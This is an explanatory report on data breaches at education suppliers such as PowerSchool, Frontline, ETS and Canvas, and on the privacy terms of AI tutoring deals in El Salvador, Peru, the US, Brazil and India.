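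In October 2025 a judge sentenced the PowerSchool hacker to four years in prison and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and about $14.08 million in restitution. Prosecutors had sought seven years, according to The Record's *PowerSchool hacker sentenced to 4 years in prison*. The restitution seems meant mostly to repay PowerSchool, since it is close to what the breach cost the company, including identity theft monitoring for victims. The hacker, who is 20, is unlikely to be able to pay it in full.

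Students and families have had to seek redress in the civil courts. A lawsuit over the breach, which exposed millions of children's records, was still open in November 2026, according to Haimson's *In which NYC Department of Education proves once again it has little* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that PowerSchool's owner, the investment firm Bain Capital, ordered job cuts that pushed security work to offshore contractors with lax practices. No court has ruled on that allegation, and Haimson is a privacy campaigner and a longstanding critic of such contracts. She also reports that, despite the breach, a New York City education panel had just extended a contract with PowerSchool for a system that records staff absences.

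### Unacademy, Frontline Education and ETS

*We'll Fix It Later* notes that Unacademy, an Indian company that prepares students for exams, exposed more than 20 million user profiles in 2020. Its users typically sign up directly, not through a school. Like the students in the DIKSHA files, they had no data protection regulator to complain to.

Frontline Education provides software that thousands of American school districts use for staffing, business operations and special education. On 14 August 2026 it found that a flaw in another company's software had let an outsider into part of its systems. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontline Education Breach Impacts K-12 School District Staff* that the news became public on 2 October, when a customer posted Frontline's notice on Reddit. The outsider took Social Security numbers, email addresses and home addresses.

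The first reports described only employees as victims. By early November, state filings suggested that 1.3 million students and staff were affected. *Over 3 Million People Hit by Frontline Education Data Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Frontline then told Indiana regulators the total was over 3 million. The school district in Missoula, Montana, couldn't warn anyone until it heard about the breach on 26 October, more than ten weeks after Frontline found the flaw, according to *Missoula school district suffers data breach through third-party education software* (Volheim, 2026).

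Educational Testing Service (ETS), a non-profit, runs California's compulsory school tests. Hackers stole personal data from it on millions of current and former students, according to *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach* (Blume, Khouri and Kaleem, 2026), a Los Angeles Times report carried by Education Week. Access again came through a compromised login, according to *ETS Breach Exposes Millions of California Students’ Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026). The login opened a file transfer site, a server that organisations use to send each other large batches of records. The intruder copied files at various times from 22 May to 18 September 2026, and ETS discovered this a week after the copying stopped.

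According to the state, the ETS files contained no Social Security numbers or passwords, but they may still be more sensitive than a list of logins. *California warns all public school students of data stolen in contractor breach* (Greig, 2026) lists home address, race, country of origin, type of disability, test results and eligibility for programmes that serve poor, migrant and homeless children. The breach covers everyone enrolled since 2023, as well as students who had left a California school since 2006 without confirming a transfer to another one, so some victims are probably in their thirties. There would have been less data to steal if ETS and the state had deleted old records once they no longer needed them.

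### What carries over to AI tutors

None of these products was an AI tutor. PowerSchool's stolen data came from a records database, Frontline's from administrative systems and ETS's from a testing service, while Unacademy sold courses. The thefts therefore can't show how often AI tutors leak data or whether using a language model makes a leak more likely.

The same methods would work just as well against an AI tutor, because its supplier also has support staff with powerful logins, runs other companies' software and moves class lists in bulk files. In the DIKSHA exposure, outsiders didn't even need a password. An AI tutor that sends students' messages to a separate model provider adds at least one more place to attack.

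The nearest precedent for a leak of tutor conversations is the spring 2026 breach of Canvas, a platform that schools and universities use for course materials and for messages between students and teachers. A criminal group called ShinyHunters broke into it. Canvas's supplier, Instructure, detected the intrusion on 29 April and told affected institutions on 5 May, according to On EdTech, a blog about education technology. On 7 May a ransom message appeared on the platform. The stolen data included names, email addresses, student ID numbers and users' messages. Instructure's *Security Incident Update & FAQs* reports that course content and submitted work, which it classes as "core learning data", are safe.

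That distinction is little comfort to a student who told a teacher about an illness to explain a late essay. With an AI tutor it would disappear, because she would mention her mother's illness in the same conversation as the lesson.

The intruders got in through a flaw connected with Canvas's free teacher accounts, which teachers without a budget are likely to use. Instructure shut those accounts down while it investigated, but restored Canvas sooner for paying customers.

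### A thousand schools or one supplier

OPB's *Deal reached with hackers to delete data stolen* (2026) reports that ShinyHunters claimed to have data from nearly 9,000 schools and 275 million people. The group could reach so many schools because they all used one supplier. The following illustration uses invented numbers to separate the effect of sharing a supplier from the effect of bad security.

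Suppose there are 1,000 schools with 500 students each. If every school keeps its own records and has an independent 1% chance of a breach each year, about ten schools a year will have one, exposing an average of 10 × 500 = 5,000 students. If all the schools use one supplier, which also has a 1% chance of a breach each year, the average is still 0.01 × 500,000 = 5,000 students.

| | 1,000 separate schools | One shared supplier |
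|---|---|---|
| Average students exposed per year | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | Over 99.9% | 1% |
| Students exposed by one breach | 500 | 500,000 |
| One student's risk over 12 school years | About 11% | About 11% |

A student faces the same risk whether each school holds its own data or a shared supplier holds it all, but a breach at the supplier affects far more families at once. After a breach at one school, the head can phone 500 families, and a regulator can cope with ten such cases a year. After a breach at the supplier, half a million families need help from one helpline in the same week. Schools may also lose a service they all rely on. Instructure took Canvas offline just before final exams, which locked out millions of students, according to The Record's *Instructure pays ransom after Canvas incident as Congress announces investigation*.

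It is also unrealistic to give the supplier and each school the same 1% risk. The supplier's risk is higher because half a million records justify months of a thief's effort, while breaking into 1,000 schools one at a time earns little from each. But the schools' risks are less independent than the illustration assumes, because many schools run the same software. One flaw in it can let attackers into all of them, much as a flaw in another company's product let attackers into Frontline.

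### When the shared supplier is safer

Storing records with a shared supplier exposes fewer students on average whenever the supplier's yearly chance of a breach is lower than each school's own. For example, if 500,000 students attend schools that each have a 3% chance, and the supplier has a 1% chance, an average of 15,000 students a year are exposed when schools keep the records and 5,000 when the supplier does. Nobody has reliable figures for either chance, but a small school with no one to install updates or notice a strange login is probably more likely to be breached than a competent supplier. A shared service is usually the better choice for that school, even though a breach would expose more students at once.

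In an American survey led by the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, slightly over half of schools or districts reported a cybersecurity incident in the past year (Merod, 2026, *Cybersecurity incidents hit over 50% of schools and districts in past year*). The Center also runs a free security service for schools. During the 2025–26 school year, the 1,764 school organisations using it had over 11,600 incidents that needed a response, an average of more than six each. An incident isn't necessarily a breach, and many of these were probably minor.

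In the same survey, 83% of schools and districts said they used multi-factor authentication. A district that required it of every teacher could still have lost its records through PowerSchool's portal, which did not require it. Before signing a contract, a head teacher with no technical training can ask a supplier whether every login needs a second proof of identity, including those of support staff and contractors. She can also ask whether one login can open every school's records, when the supplier deletes the records of students who have left, and how many days it will take to report a data theft.

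Schools can share staff as well as software. *The Cost of Federal Cuts*, by the school technology leaders' association CoSN, recommends that California pay county education offices to provide security for small districts. Each district could keep its own database while a county specialist looks after several of them. This avoids storing all the records in one place, but it requires a public body with the money to pay for it.

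Many districts lack that money even in the United States. The average district spent 8% or less of its IT budget on security in 2021, according to the Center for Internet Security's *K-12 Orgs Concerned about Security Budget, Threats*. In a more recent industry survey, summarised by the consultancy Whiteboard Advisors, four in five districts believed AI was increasing their security risk, but only 11% had a formal process for vetting AI in school software. Two thirds ranked lack of support from their leaders among their smallest problems. The districts recognised the risk but lacked the staff to deal with it. Schools in poorer countries are unlikely to be better staffed, though American surveys can't measure the size of their shortage.

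### Why suppliers put protection off

Staff shortages explain less at a company like PowerSchool, which Bain Capital bought for $5.6 billion in 2024. Meghna Manoj Nair and Rachel Greenstadt of New York University studied how education companies and organisations make decisions about data protection. For *We'll Fix It Later*, released in September 2026, they contacted about 100 people and interviewed 12 for 30 to 45 minutes each. Ten worked in the United States, including a data scientist, a product manager, a start-up founder, a teacher and two district technology staff. The other two worked in India, one as a manager at an education non-profit and the other as a tutor at a software company.

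All 12 participants recognised privacy as important, but all described organisations that put it off. The founder, whose start-up had since closed or moved on, said of security, "Once we had our pilots going, then we'd start implementing what was necessary." Participants often treated security and privacy as the same task.

Nair and Greenstadt describe a cycle that runs through the life of a product:

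1. When a team seeks funding, privacy has no obvious return, so it loses to features that funders can see.
2. While engineers build the product, they rely on the default protections of a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Two interviewees described storing their user data this way.
3. Pilot users comment on whether the product is easy to use. They seldom mention privacy, and the team takes their silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.
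4. When schools buy the product, responsibility passes to them, whether or not they have anyone to take it on. In one school, the principal was the "go-to tech guy".
5. AI features send data to places that users can't see, which makes complaints even less likely.
6. A breach or other incident finally gets attention. The company repairs that fault, the incentives stay as they were, and the cycle starts again.

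It is reasonable for a start-up to rely on a cloud company to protect its servers, since the cloud company can probably do it better. But the start-up still has to decide which employees can open student records and how long to keep them, and a team that thinks of security as the cloud company's job may never make those decisions.

The cycle also depends on who is harmed by delay. Some customers will leave a shop that loses their data, but a student usually can't leave the software her school has chosen, and harm that appears years later is hard to trace to a supplier. Some organisations in the study lacked staff or money for privacy. In others, tracking users was part of the product's value, so spending more on privacy would have hurt the business. A grant for a security engineer could help the first group, while the second would need a rule or a customer that demanded better privacy.

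PowerSchool fits the last step of the cycle better than the earlier ones. After the theft, it changed the passwords for all PowerSource accounts and tightened its password rules, both of which it could have done before. But it had already been paying for monitoring, so it had not postponed all protection. The breach shows that its security programme lacked one control.

### Scoring 48 privacy policies

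Nair and Greenstadt then checked whether the same pattern appeared in public documents from 48 prominent platforms: 18 for American schools, 14 for American universities and adult learners, 11 for Indian schools and exam preparation, two for Indian universities, and three built around AI. Two coders separately read what each platform published within a click or two of its home page and scored it 0, 1 or 2 on each of five dimensions.

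An invented policy for an AI maths tutor shows how the scoring works:

> We collect only what we need for teaching: your name, school year, answers and chat messages. We share data with trusted partners. We follow the rules on children's data in India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act. Our app personalises your learning. We use industry-standard security. You can email our help desk with questions.

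| Dimension | What earns 2 points | Average of the 48 | Invented policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Specific types of data, with a commitment to collect little | 1.81 | 2 |
| Sharing with other companies | Named recipients | 1.46 | 1, for unnamed "partners" |
| Children and consent | The law, the practice and a dedicated section | 1.05 | 1, for citing the law alone |
| AI and automated decisions | AI named, with its training or decisions explained | 0.90 | 1, for vague "personalises" |
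| Accountability and breaches | A named contact, a timeline and a security standard | 1.07 | 1, for general assurances |
| Total out of 10 | | 6.29 | 6 |

The invented policy sounds responsible and scores close to the average, but it doesn't tell parents that a language model writes the replies, which company runs that model, or when they would hear about a data theft. To gain the four missing points, the supplier would have to name its model provider and anyone else who receives the data, explain how parents consent, disclose whether chats train the model, and commit to a contact, a deadline and a security standard.

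Of the 48 real platforms, 16 (33%) disclosed nothing meaningful about AI even though they had visible AI features. Only 19% received full marks for accountability. Another 73% received the middle score, usually because they gave a general email address, used vague language about breaches or claimed "industry-standard" security.

American school platforms averaged 7.47 out of 10, American university and adult platforms 5.50, and Indian school and exam platforms 4.77. The differences were statistically significant. American school platforms did clearly better on children's consent, which US law regulates directly, but had no comparable lead on AI or accountability. Nair and Greenstadt conclude that regulation improves what it specifically requires and little else. That is plausible, but a comparison at a single point in time can't prove that the law caused the difference.

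The totals are also a little unfair to platforms for adults, which lose points for not discussing children. Indian school platforms have less excuse for this omission. Their low score may partly reflect India's new data protection law, which the government was still bringing into force during the study. The group included only 11 Indian platforms, so their score is a poor guide to the whole Indian market.

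To measure how far the coders agreed, the study uses Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would happen by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The average over the five dimensions was 0.78, which is good. Kappa was lower for AI disclosure (0.65) and accountability (0.645), where the policies were vaguest. For AI disclosure, the coders gave identical scores to 77% of platforms, and the formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 34%. They never differed by two points on accountability, and rarely did on the other dimensions. But the coders could revise their scores after discussion, and the paper doesn't make clear whether it measured agreement before or after.

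### How far the study can be trusted

Twelve interviews can reveal a pattern but can't show how common it is. Three more people wanted to take part, but confidentiality agreements or company rules prevented them, and no large commercial platform or regulator is directly represented. Companies that forbid their staff to talk about privacy may well handle it differently from those that don't. Two of the 12 were interns, who see how engineers work but not why executives set a budget. Only two interviewees were in India, so the cycle mainly describes American organisations.

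The policy audit is not fully independent support for the interviews, because Nair based its scoring partly on what the interviewees had said. It also covers only suppliers' documents, not their security practices. A zero means that a reader couldn't easily find a disclosure, though the company may still have sound internal rules. A supplier could also score ten while leaving its support portal open to anyone with a stolen password.

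Even so, a ministry could use the five dimensions as a cheap first filter for comparing tutors. A start-up with three engineers could also follow Nair and Greenstadt's suggestion that, before students use a new feature, the employee responsible for it should write one page on what it collects, who receives the data, whether the data train a model and who will handle an incident.

### What thieves do with school records

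A criminal with someone's Social Security number, name and birth date can apply for credit as that person. Children make good targets because they seldom borrow money, so nobody checks their credit records. The fraud may go undetected for years, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Critical Support for Navigating the PowerSchool Breach*. A girl whose details leak at nine might learn of the fraud at eighteen, when a bank refuses her a student loan. Muncaster also warns of tax scams and more convincing phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

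Records without such numbers can still be misused. As with DIKSHA's test scores, a caller can quote them to pose as an official. A home address can lead a violent parent to a family that has moved away from him. Leaked medical or disciplinary notes can embarrass a student long after she leaves school, and she can't replace them as she could a stolen bank card. The accounts of the ETS and Frontline breaches don't report that anyone had yet used the stolen records in these ways.

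A breach can disrupt a whole school at once. The Center for Internet Security reports that after the PowerSchool breach, at least one district in Pennsylvania shut down its network and others went back to manual processes. The disruption reached gradebooks, school meals and transport. Families that rely on free school lunches feel this sooner than those with enough food at home and a car.

Recovery is also likely to be harder for poorer families. This is an inference from the steps involved, not from data on victims' incomes. First, the family has to hear about the theft. Frontline planned to notify people by email and post. California is also sending notices about ETS, whose stolen files include children eligible for help because they are homeless, and a letter to an old address won't reach them. Someone then has to read the notice, possibly in a second language, judge whether it is a scam,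 and sign up for monitoring, which requires an email account and a reliable connection.

If fraud occurs, a parent may spend days on the phone to banks and government offices. A salaried parent can make some of these calls at work, while a parent paid by the hour loses wages. A wealthier family can hire a lawyer or cover a $200 loss until the bank returns the money, but a poorer family may need that money for rent. Even changing a phone number to stop fraudulent calls can cut a family off from employers and mobile banking.

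During the Canvas breach, the FBI advised students to wait for their institution to tell them which data the thieves had taken. This advice works if the institution has someone who can read the supplier's notice, check the affected accounts and answer parents' questions. Families may wait a long time at a school where the principal is also the technician.

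## AI tutoring in El Salvador's public schools

On 11 December 2025, El Salvador's government and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced that they would bring its language model, Grok, to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million students within two years. Being able to offer a supplier a million students at once might give a national government bargaining power that a principal who is also the school's technician lacks.

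Other governments made similar deals that winter. A news article carried by the National Education Policy Center (2026) lists Microsoft AI tools for more than 200,000 students and educators in the United Arab Emirates, and ChatGPT for 165,000 educators in Kazakhstan. El Salvador's plan was much larger than either.

The country's schools are also going through a World Bank-supported reform that includes virtual tutors and real-time monitoring of learning. The reform began before the xAI deal, and most accounts of one programme don't mention the other.

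### The agreement with xAI

xAI (2025) promised tutoring that follows the curriculum and adapts to each student's "pace, preferences, and mastery level". That requires a learner model for each child and some record of her preferences, which ordinary exercise software doesn't collect. xAI and the government planned to build the system together and generate new "methodologies, datasets, and frameworks" to guide the use of AI in classrooms worldwide.

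xAI didn't define "datasets". The word could mean a table showing how many sixth-graders struggle with fractions, which would identify nobody. It could also mean millions of exercise answers stored under code numbers, the kind of log that researchers use to set a learner model's slip and guess rates. At worst it could mean full conversations, including whatever students typed about themselves and their families. A press release isn't a contract, so the agreement itself may be more specific.

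### How a company trains a model on student conversations

Grok's underlying model does not change when it answers a student, because training happens separately. The company gathers stored conversations, ideally removes names, and has people or software mark the replies that worked. It then makes many small adjustments to the model's internal numbers so that similar replies become more likely. Tutoring conversations are well suited to training because a student's next exercise often shows whether an explanation helped.

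Salvadoran students could benefit from AI tutors trained on their data. A model trained on their Spanish, their textbooks' wording and their typical mistakes should explain fractions better to next year's class. Few companies would otherwise collect this material for a country of about six million people.

The loss of privacy is hard to reverse. A filter that removes a girl's name from a conversation may leave in a sentence about her mother's illness and market stall, from which neighbours could recognise the family. Language models occasionally reproduce passages from their training text, and deleting the girl's conversation later doesn't undo the training. To remove its influence with certainty, the company would have to retrain the model without it, which it is unlikely to do for one child.

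Students answer the tutor's questions in order to learn. Using those answers to improve the Salvadoran tutor is fairly close to that purpose, but using them to improve the version of Grok that xAI sells to other customers is not, and would be misuse even without a data breach.

### What had reached schools by late 2026

The World Bank-backed reform started with ten schools in 2024, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). It grew into a pilot of 171 public schools. In June 2026 the OECD assessed the pilot with PISA for Schools, a school-level version of its international PISA test. El Salvador in English's *Bukele* (2026) describes the pilot as combining AI tutors, teacher support, learning materials, continuous assessment and classroom monitoring.

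*Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* (Carranza, 2026) reports that the programme had reached more than 1,000 schools by 7 September and that President Nayib Bukele wanted it in the whole public system within 18 months. The programme aims to benefit about 500,000 students, according to Estrategia & Negocios. That is about 500 per school, compared with about 200 nationwide based on xAI's figures. The first thousand schools therefore seem to be the larger ones, and the remaining 4,000 or so are probably smaller, more rural and harder to connect.

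It is less clear how much of the tutoring uses Grok. On 30 August Musk wrote "Grok providing schooling in El Salvador" above a post about an interview with Jen Kha, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Kha had said the country put Grok in its schools for free. *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026) reports that Bukele replied by promising great news within a week but gave no details. The news was probably the pilot's test results, which Bukele was publicising by early September.

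One outlet connects the two programmes. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) reports that the government is developing the pilot's AI tools with Grok, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, while the World Bank and two regional development banks support the wider reform. So Grok probably powers some of what students in the pilot schools use. But the pilot began before the xAI agreement, and nobody has said how many students use Grok, so the thousand schools in the reform can't all be counted as using it.

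### The World Bank loan and the data it calls for

On 31 March 2026 the World Bank (2026) approved a $501 million loan for AprendES, a programme for grades 2 to 11 that the education ministry will run. El Salvador's Legislative Assembly ratified the loan with 56 votes, according to Dinero's *Assembly approves over US$501 million to modernize education system with technology*. The loan came too late to explain much of the June test results. The Bank's announcement lists AI among the technologies that can personalise learning but does not mention Grok or xAI.

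The Bank releases money as the ministry shows progress in learning, "effective use of technology" and stronger institutions. This is a sensible way to avoid paying for unused tablets, but it also gives the ministry a financial reason to record how much students use the software. The ministry could prove use with totals for each school, or with a sample of classes, without sending officials any child's history. However, a real-time dashboard of named students would also meet the condition, and a supplier may find it easier to sell.

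Each public-school student in El Salvador already has a tracking number, the NIE. An AI tutor that stored its conversations under that number could easily link them to a student's attendance and marks for as long as she stays in school. Using a separate code that only her school could match to her name would prevent this.

The ministry has had trouble tracking equipment. El Salvador Now's *Computers failed to curb dropout rates* (2026) describes a 2023 audit of an earlier scheme that gave students computers. At least 1,439 recipients had dropped out of school in 2021 and 2022, and the ministry's records were too poor for the auditors to verify that thousands of devices had been delivered. A missing laptop that is still logged in to a tutor could expose a student's conversations to whoever has it.

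### Terms that families would need to know

The table lists the terms needed to judge how well a national AI tutor protects students' privacy. "Published" means a party to the programme has announced the term, "reported" means it comes from a news outlet, and "unknown" means public announcements and press reports don't settle it.

| Term | Question | xAI agreement | World Bank-backed reform |
|---|---|---|---|
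| Controller | Who decides how student data are used? | Unknown | Published: the ministry runs AprendES. Its legal role for tutor data is unknown |
| Storage place | Which country and company hold the data? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Retention | When does each kind of record expire? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Model training | May a supplier train models on conversations? | Published: an aim to create "datasets". Permission to train is unknown | Unknown |
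| Subcontractors | Which other companies receive data? | Unknown | Reported: tools developed with Grok, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs. What data each receives is unknown |
| Audit | Who may inspect the suppliers' systems? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Deletion | Can a family have a record erased, including backups? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Exit | Who keeps the records when the contract ends? | Published: a two-year rollout. What follows is unknown | Published: a government programme until 2031. The handover is unknown |

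*Accelerate Learning in El Salvador with Digital Innovation*, an entry in Early Warning System's database of development-bank projects, links to the loan agreement and an environmental and social assessment. Those documents could set data conditions for the ministry, but loan papers don't usually include a ministry's contracts with its software suppliers.

The exit terms deserve more attention because, if Grok really is free, the ministry has no payment to withhold if xAI breaks a promise. xAI could also start charging after two years, once teachers have built their lessons around the tutor and xAI holds the learner models of a million students. The ministry could protect itself by requiring xAI to hand over students' answers in a standard format and then delete its own copies, with an outside auditor to confirm the deletion.

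Where the data are stored also affects what a Salvadoran family can do. If xAI keeps the conversations in the United States, Salvadoran officials can ask to inspect the servers but can't easily compel access. Local storage would make inspections easier to enforce, but it would also make the conversations easier to obtain for a government that some families fear.

### The 2024 data protection law

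El Salvador's Legislative Assembly passed a general data protection law and a cybersecurity law in November 2024. The data protection law applies to both public bodies and companies, so the ministry and its suppliers have duties under it. People can ask an organisation to show them their data, correct it or delete it, and can object to how the organisation uses it. Parents would normally make these requests for children under 18, as their legal representatives.

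A ministry that runs public schools would probably justify its use of student data by its legal duties, as public authorities often do in Europe, rather than by asking each family for consent. That justification is reasonable for a class register but weak for letting a foreign company train a commercial model on the data, because schools can teach without such training. Separate parental consent would be appropriate for that use, though a parent could refuse freely only if her child would still have lessons without the tutor.

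The supervisor is the State Cybersecurity Agency, whose director the president appoints. An agency with security expertise might be good at spotting an open server like DIKSHA's. But to investigate the tutor, the agency's director would have to challenge a project that the president personally promotes. UNDP's *Diagnóstico de Preparación Digital en El Salvador 2024-2025* (2025) reviews the country's digital readiness and includes a section on data protection. It isn't fully independent of the government either, because UNDP prepared it with the presidency's Innovation Secretariat.

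### The case for reaching every school

Supporters of AI tutoring point to how little schooling many Salvadorans get. El Salvador Info's *El Salvador’s Education Ministry Confirms AI Integration* reports that the average person completes only 7.4 years of education, and argues that AI tools could give consistent support and personalised practice. A child in a village school without a specialist maths teacher could get the same explanation as a child in the capital, at any hour.

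In the June results, the 1,198 students scored close to the German and Swedish averages in PISA 2022, and the World Bank called this surprising and very encouraging, according to Periódico Equilibrium's *Banco Mundial reconoce avances en la educación en El Salvador* (2026). El Salvador in English (2026) also reports a rise in teacher attendance.

Neither result isolates the effect of AI. Bukele has stressed that the scores aren't a national average and that the pilot also included infrastructure, training and other support. The government chose schools that had adequate buildings, an internet connection and a community willing to take part. Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026) reports that he acknowledged a selection effect but argued that the government can create the same conditions elsewhere by installing connections and training teachers.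 That may be true of connections, but a community's willingness to take part is harder to create. The sample was also small, at about seven students per school, so it matters how the assessors chose them.

Supporters could also make a privacy argument, but they seldom do. Many students already use consumer chatbots for homework, under whatever default settings the company has chosen for training on their data. A national contract could turn off that training for all of them at once.

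### The case against

Some critics object to the choice of Grok. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'MechaHitler' Grok Backs El Salvador to Bring 'AI-Powered' Education* reports that the chatbot had generated offensive content and once called itself "MechaHitler". This raises a concern about the content children might see rather than the data Grok collects about them. The episode also predates the agreement, and a tutor with its own instructions and filters may behave quite differently from the public chatbot. Still, the episode is a good reason to ask for test results before a national launch.

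The government's record raises more direct privacy concerns. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) is mainly about DoctorSV, a state telemedicine app, but lists earlier problems. In 2021 business people, journalists and human rights activists reported that someone had used their personal data without permission in Chivo Wallet, the state's bitcoin app. Hackers broke into several government institutions in 2024. The government also faces allegations over the use of Pegasus spyware to track journalists.

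This makes it important to know which officials can read students' conversations with a tutor, though it doesn't show that a tutor has leaked anything. El Salvador has been under a state of exception since 2022, and police have arrested tens of thousands of people under it. A student might tell a tutor that she can't concentrate because soldiers took her brother away, or that he is hiding at their aunt's house. An official with authorised access to that conversation could put her family in danger.

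Some officials present light regulation as an advantage. Global Voices quotes Stacy Herbert, director of the National Bitcoin Office, who called El Salvador "the World's AI Sandbox" and contrasted it with countries that build "regulatory walls". Light regulation can help a government learn quickly, and a small country may have few other ways to attract a leading AI company. But children can't opt out of a maths lesson at school as easily as adults can opt out of using a bitcoin wallet.

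### Brazil's order against X

On 16 December 2024, Brazil's National Data Protection Authority barred X, Musk's social network, from training AI on the personal data of its child users in Brazil. Human Rights Watch's *Brazil Bans X from Using Children to Power Its AI* reports that the regulator also barred X from sharing their data with other companies to train generative AI. In July, a user had noticed that X had opted everyone into having their data used to train the chatbot Grok, without telling them or asking for consent.

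X had five business days to comply, and ten to make further changes to its privacy policy so that it could no longer collect Brazilian users' data for unspecified purposes. The authority could act under Brazil's existing data protection law, which allowed companies to use children's data only in the children's best interest and with a parent's specific consent. Earlier that year the authority had temporarily stopped Meta from training AI on users' data, and it later kept the ban in place for children.

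The order covers a social network, so it wouldn't automatically apply to conversations with a tutor, and it doesn't protect anyone in El Salvador. Five months passed between the discovery and the order, and a ban on further use doesn't remove anything a model has already learned. X also has to know which of its users are children, which is difficult when a twelve-year-old can enter a false birth date. A school tutor wouldn't have this problem, because the ministry knows every student's age.

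### Microsoft's agreement with American teachers

In September 2026 Microsoft accepted privacy and safety standards drafted by the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with nearly 1.9 million members. Education Week (2026) describes a 30-page memorandum between the company and the union's National Academy for AI Instruction. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, insisted on "legally enforceable provisions" and called anything less "simply a wish list."

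*Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* (Keierleber) reports that Microsoft may not train AI models on student or teacher data, must report a breach within 72 hours, and may not offer chatbots "designed to foster emotional attachment". It also reports that a school can end its contract and seek damages if Microsoft breaks the terms. *Microsoft no podrá usar los datos de estudiantes* (Enrico, 2026) adds that the company may not sell the data or use them for advertising or product development, and must accept outside audits.

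The training ban has one exception, for information that could help protect students. This exception may cover the most sensitive messages, because a company that wants to train a filter to detect self-harm needs examples of students writing about it. A contract could let the company train on these messages but require it to remove identifying details first and use the messages for nothing else.

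Accounts differ on who gets the protection. Enrico, relaying the Associated Press, reports that the terms apply from 1 November to schools with existing Microsoft contracts. Keierleber describes a rider that districts can add to those contracts, and Microsoft told him in early December that about two dozen districts had shown interest. If a district has to sign the rider, most American students don't yet have its protection. The remedies also belong to the schools, so a parent would have to persuade the district to act.

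The standards' ban on training and right to damages go further than any announced term of the Salvadoran agreement. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for a halt to classroom AI, calls the standards "a giant nothingburger" because they don't address the effects on children's learning and well-being, which is a fair complaint about AI in schools generally.

### The pilot in Lima

Peru is using AI tutoring on a smaller scale. Since March 2026, an AI maths tutor and career coach called Eligiendo mi Camino ("Choosing My Path") has reached about 4,500 final-year secondary students in 85 public schools in Lima. Only 13% of Peru's secondary students reach the expected level in maths. The World Bank runs the wider programme with the education technology company uDocz, Anthropic and Microsoft. A randomised trial is under way to find out how to design tutors that build lasting skills.

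The career coach asks students what they enjoy, how they spend their free time and whether they prefer numbers or words. A few answers may reveal more about a student than a year of maths exercises, and the student would have good reason to keep them from an employer. The Bank calls for appropriate safeguards where students are involved, but in its account of the project it doesn't explain what these are, who holds the answers or whether any of the companies may train models on them.

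Peru's pilot has the advantage of being small, though its disclosure is not exemplary. If something goes wrong, the government can notify the 4,500 students, most of whom are close to adulthood, and stop the tutor without disrupting lessons nationwide. It can also set data terms before expanding the pilot.

### What leverage changed

Brazil had no contract with X, but its regulator could still order the company to make changes within days. As in El Salvador, the president appoints the authority's directors, but Brazil's Senate must approve them and they serve fixed terms, which makes it easier for them to confront a powerful company. El Salvador's law gives families comparable rights, but it is unclear whether its supervisor would enforce them against a partner of the government.

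In the United States, the pressure came from customers. New York City suspended students' use of AI tools in elementary and middle schools in early September, Los Angeles announced restrictions within days, and Microsoft made its announcement about a week later. The timing suggests that the prospect of losing customers helped, though work on the 30-page memorandum must have begun earlier. The union and Microsoft also already had a relationship, since Microsoft helps fund the academy that signed the memorandum. Anthropic has since accepted the same standards.

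Even very large customers don't always get the terms they want. According to Keierleber, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate Google after the company said districts opting out of its AI features would lose access to its search engine. A district can refuse a new chatbot fairly easily, but not a service its schools already use every day. El Salvador will have the same problem if it waits to negotiate terms until the tutor is in every school.

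The ministry still has leverage, because xAI advertises the project as the world's first nationwide AI education programme and needs the remaining schools to make it nationwide. The ministry could refuse to connect more schools to Grok until xAI accepts a training ban, a deletion schedule and outside audits, terms much like those Microsoft has already accepted. Bukele would have to agree to delay a project he has promised to finish in 18 months. The Associated Press's *El Salvador teams up with Elon Musk's xAI* (2025) portrays the deal as another of his big bets on technology, after he made bitcoin legal tender in 2021.

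The World Bank also has leverage because it already ties its payments to effective use of technology. It could count use as effective only where the ministry has published the data terms. Families who believe AprendES has harmed them can also complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel, which may investigate whether the Bank followed its own policies. The panel can't order xAI to delete a conversation, and a family complaining only about Grok would first have to show that the Bank had helped pay for it.

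## Consent and tracking under India's student data rules

India's education ministry wants every student to keep a single number from school enrolment into later life. The Automated Permanent Academic Account Registry (APAAR), launched by the ministry in 2023, issues a 12-digit number tied to Aadhaar, the national identity system. The number links to a digital store of marksheets, degrees and co-curricular achievements, according to Telangana Today's *SC to direct CBSE to add opt-out option in APAAR consent forms* (2026). Parents have challenged APAAR in court because the consent form gave them no way to refuse.

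India also has a general data protection law, passed in 2023, which treats everyone under 18 as a child and bars organisations from tracking children. Its main requirements are due to take effect in May 2027. Schools have an exemption that covers much of what adaptive software does.

### How one number joins separate records

A school, an exam board and a scholarship office each keep their own list of students. Without a shared number, an official has to combine the lists by matching names and birth dates, which often fails. If 2,000 girls in one school year of a large state are called Anjali Kumari, about five or six share each birthday, and clerks may have spelled some of the names differently. With a unique number for each student on every list, a computer can combine one girl's records in seconds.

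Combining a girl's records can reveal something that no single office knew. The exam board has her marks, the scholarship office has her family's income, and a maths app has an estimate that she is three years behind in fractions. Together, these records show that she is poor and will probably fail maths, which might interest a coaching company or an employer. Someone with access to two of the lists can match them without building a central database. The court cases over APAAR did not establish whether any adaptive app stores her APAAR number.

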